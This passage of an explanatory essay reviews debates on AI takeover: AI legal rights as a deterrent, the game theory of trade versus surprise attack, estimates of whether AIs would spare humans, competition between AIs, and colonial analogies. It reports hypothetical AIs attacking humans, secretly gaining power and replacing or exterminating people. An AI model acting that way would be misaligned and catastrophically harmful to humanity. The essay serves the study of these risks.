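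Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side and leaves both free to make another. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off is also unreliable, because it benefits AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it.

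This result depends on trade being fairly certain to continue for a long time. If the chance that trade ends before each new deal is above 0.06%, the expected total never reaches 5,000. The model also gives the winner of a war a fixed reward, although an AI that had taken everything could keep using what it took. If that AI could produce 4 on its own in the time a deal takes, trade would never catch up.

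Fear alone could start a war, as it could between rival AI owners. Even if peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should attack if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to attack at the same time. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and war are stable in their model. They suggest granting AIs rights while they are still weak, to show that humans intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. In Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, there is less violence between them today. But neither community could replace the other with copies of itself, as AIs might be able to do with humans.

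Seth Herd raises this problem in a forum discussion of the proposal, also titled *AI rights for human safety*. Economists usually assume that the number of workers grows slowly, but AIs can produce new workers the way a factory produces goods. Herd argues that once there is a cheap AI for every task, people will have a comparative advantage only in work that customers want a human to do. He thinks this could happen in 10 to 30 years. A misaligned AI might also respect human property only until it was rich enough to take it, so legal rights could just give it time to prepare.

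Salib replied that nothing is guaranteed, but useful trade could last much longer than most people assume, because it depends on which resource AIs are short of. He compared humans to South Koreans, who became rich by trading with a richer United States. AIs might own nearly all the world's property while people lived far better than they do today, though humans would probably not have control.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, and they would punish AIs that secretly gained power. Herd suggested limiting rights to the first AIs and capping their wealth. Either plan needs an authority strong enough to enforce it. Legal rights might discourage AIs from seizing power, but they offer people little protection once humans no longer run the courts. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights make no difference to an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear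 from people and nothing to gain from trade.

### How much kindness would be enough?

If people are neither useful nor dangerous, their survival depends on whether any powerful AI cares about them. Soares argues that an AI with no such concern would kill everyone even without wanting to. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could use, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect all the light, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people, since they had built one superintelligence and might build another.

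Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month and reduce its eventual resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and other causes that bring them no profit. Training seems to give AIs messy preferences, so they could plausibly have some slight concern for the civilisation that made them. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

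Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who could use it. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would collect slightly less energy if it left a gap for the Earth, so it would leave one only if its goals favored doing so.

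This argument is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system will protect us, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who agrees that an AI would need some motive to spare us. He and Soares disagree about how likely that motive is. Soares thinks making an AI care about us even a little is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. An AI might also care about something close to humans and replace us with a version it liked better.

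AI Impacts gives a reason for more optimism. People already differ in their values, so an AI whose values were only slightly wrong might be no worse than putting another person in charge. Programs that learn to generate pictures of faces rarely leave out the nose, and an AI trained on human values might also get them mostly right. But those programs don't search everything the universe could contain for the best possible face. A powerful AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare could search for the most efficient way to satisfy that idea, and the result might have little to do with humans.

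Whether an AI cares enough about humans to save them also depends on how it values very large amounts. A billionth of a billion galaxies is still a galaxy, with roughly 100 billion stars. An AI that cares about people enough to give up one star for them, but not a galaxy, would let them die if saving them took a galaxy.

Sparing humans could also take more than leaving a gap in the solar collectors. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and an AI could use that mass to make computers. If it took the Sun apart, it would have to give people another source of light and heat. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted to provide this replacement could spare the energy.

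Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these give about a 68% chance that humans survive because of such a motive. One of his readers put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and keeping his other estimate, lowers the 68% to 12%. Nobody has evidence that could settle how likely the motive is, and much of the disagreement about extinction comes from different guesses about it.

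### What changes when there are several AIs?

With several AIs, there is a better chance that at least one cares about people. If each of five AIs independently has a 20% chance of caring slightly about people, there is about a 67% chance that at least one does. That AI could ask for the Earth when the AIs divide up resources. If it owned a tenth of all resources and had to give the others a billionth of the total in exchange, it would give up only a hundred-millionth of its own share.

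The other AIs might demand much more if they knew how much it would give up. They could also threaten to hurt people unless it gave them what they wanted. Greenblatt considers such threats unlikely, but warns that the outcome could be worse than death.

Competition can also greatly increase what an AI loses by sparing humans. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and keeping the Earth livable would set one of them back by a month. With no rival, the delay might lose it a billionth of everything it could eventually own. If a rival keeps growing, the AI that waits ends up half as strong as the other, and its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third, a loss more than 100 million times as large. If both agreed to wait, their shares would stay equal and sparing humans would again take little from either.

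Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs might need to grow quickly or take resources from people to win, even if none of them wanted people dead. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects one AI to get far ahead. If he is wrong and several AIs remain in the race, Christiano's concern becomes more serious. Distrust between AIs can protect humans while humans can still help one side, but it could get them killed once they have nothing to offer.

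Rival AIs might also discourage one another from attacking people. One participant in the discussion of AI rights argued that an AI that helped exterminate humanity would have to live with partners it knew to be ruthless, so it might prefer a secure place in human society. Herd agreed that several AIs could keep one another in check, but pointed out that they would have to catch every attempt to expand secretly, including any underground or elsewhere in the solar system.

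### Bees, horses and colonies

Very unequal species often live side by side, which might suggest that humans and AIs could too. Some help each other. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that safely enter predators' mouths to clean their teeth, and humans protect bees, which pollinate crops. Others avoid each other because fighting isn't worth the trouble, which is why swimmers avoid jellyfish. Humans ignore most other species, such as plankton.

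These relationships depend on conditions that AIs could remove. Unlike a predator, which can't build a better cleaner fish, a superintelligence could probably build a better worker than a human. Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. Swimmers can leave jellyfish alone because there is plenty of other water, but an AI that wants all the sunlight has no reason to leave any. Indifference is safe for a species only while nobody wants its habitat, and many rainforest animals have lost theirs. The sample is also biased, because the species we can observe today are the ones that survived.

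AI Impacts points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't control them, so intelligence alone doesn't bring control. This is a fair objection to the idea that a clever AI must take over, but it is less comforting once AIs control factories, power stations and weapons.

Colonial history is a closer analogy, because one side had better technology and wanted what the other had. Yudkowsky argues that Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often gained more by taking their land. The presence of several colonial powers also did little to protect the colonised. In the late 19th century, European powers divided most of Africa among themselves by negotiation, with little regard for the people who lived there.

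The comparison with colonisation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI might be trained to care about people in a way that colonial armies were not. But it is too optimistic in another. Many colonised peoples lost control of their countries but survived, and some later regained their independence. Their colonisers often needed local workers, and needed food, water and breathable air as much as the people they ruled. AIs that needed none of these could make the Earth unlivable without harming themselves.

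Rivalry between stronger powers has sometimes helped the weaker side. Ethiopia bought modern weapons from competing European powers, defeated Italy in 1896 and kept its independence. The Ethiopians could test a rifle and learn to use it themselves, but people who accepted a weapon from one superintelligence to use against another might be unable to tell whose interests it would serve.
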